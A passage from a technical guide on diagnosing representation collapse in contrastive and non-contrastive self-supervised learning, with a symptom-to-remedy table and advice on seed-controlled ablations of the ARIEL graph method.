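The better model has a much higher loss. A linear theory explains the difference much as the covariance criterion does for InfoNCE. The encoder escapes collapse along a direction only if a driving force, which grows with the covariance between the partial view and the full input, exceeds a decay that grows with the square of the predictor's weights. Large initial predictor weights therefore favour collapse.

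SimSiam's loss can mislead more subtly. As Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on increasingly large subsets of ImageNet, the model's accuracy peaked at 5% of the data and then fell, while the loss on held-out images kept decreasing.

### From symptom to remedy

The table lists the first remedy to try in each case. Most of these remedies are inferred from the mechanisms in the earlier sections, and few have been tested in controlled experiments with adversarial views.

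| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming check | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss exactly at chance, similarities near 1, gradient zero | Complete collapse, perhaps through a dead layer | Count units that output zero for every input | Restart with a lower learning rate or an activation that passes some gradient for negative inputs |
| Ordinary loss near chance, hard loss above it | The hard view pulls the encoder towards collapse | Sign of the ordinary gap plus ε₁ times the hard gap | Lower the hard pair's weight or the attack's limits at the start |
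| Plateau about 0.69 below chance | Two clusters | Histogram of similarities, effective rank near 1 | Restart with a lower learning rate, or add a regulariser that penalises outputs for varying together |
| Loss at chance, but its drop grows steadily on a logarithmic scale | Slow start | Extend the line to predict when the loss will visibly fall | Keep training |
| Loss falls while the effective rank of the embeddings falls | Dimensional collapse | Effective rank and probe accuracy of the representation | None if the probe is stable, otherwise a spread regulariser |
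| Contrastive loss near zero, tiny gradient | Saturation | Recompute the loss with many more negatives | Larger batch or higher temperature |
| Low loss, weak probe on some features | Shortcut | Probes for several features | Augmentation that alters the easy feature |
| Squared-error loss falls to zero in the first steps | Collapse without negatives | Distances between embeddings of different inputs | Wait briefly for a rise, then add a spread regulariser or shrink the initial predictor |
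| Triplet loss flat at the margin, all distances near zero | The hardest negatives are too hard | Distances over the first few hundred updates | Semi-hard negatives, or fewer candidates per anchor |
| Triplet loss flat, distances healthy | Normal hard mining | Retrieval accuracy on held-out data | None |

### Repeating the run with one term removed

Training curves suggest a cause of collapse, which can be tested by repeating the run with the same seed and one term removed, such as the hard pair or the regulariser. If the collapse disappears, that term contributed to it. On Amazon-Photo, Feng and colleagues set only ε₂, the regulariser's weight, to zero. Setting ε₁, the hard pair's weight, to zero as well would show whether the ordinary pair trains at all at the same learning rate.

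Even with the same seed, runs with and without ARIEL's attack get different random views from the second step onwards, because the attack draws random numbers when it decides which edges to flip. Using separate random-number generators for the initial weights, node sampling, augmentation and attack keeps the other random choices the same in both runs. Starting both runs from a checkpoint saved just before the curves went wrong makes the comparison better controlled, as long as the checkpoint includes the optimiser's state.

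One pair of runs is weak evidence if collapse occurs with only some seeds. Suppose the full method collapses with 3 of 10 seeds and the reduced method with none. If the term made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 21% of the time. If the full method collapsed with 5 seeds instead of 3, the probability would be about 3%.
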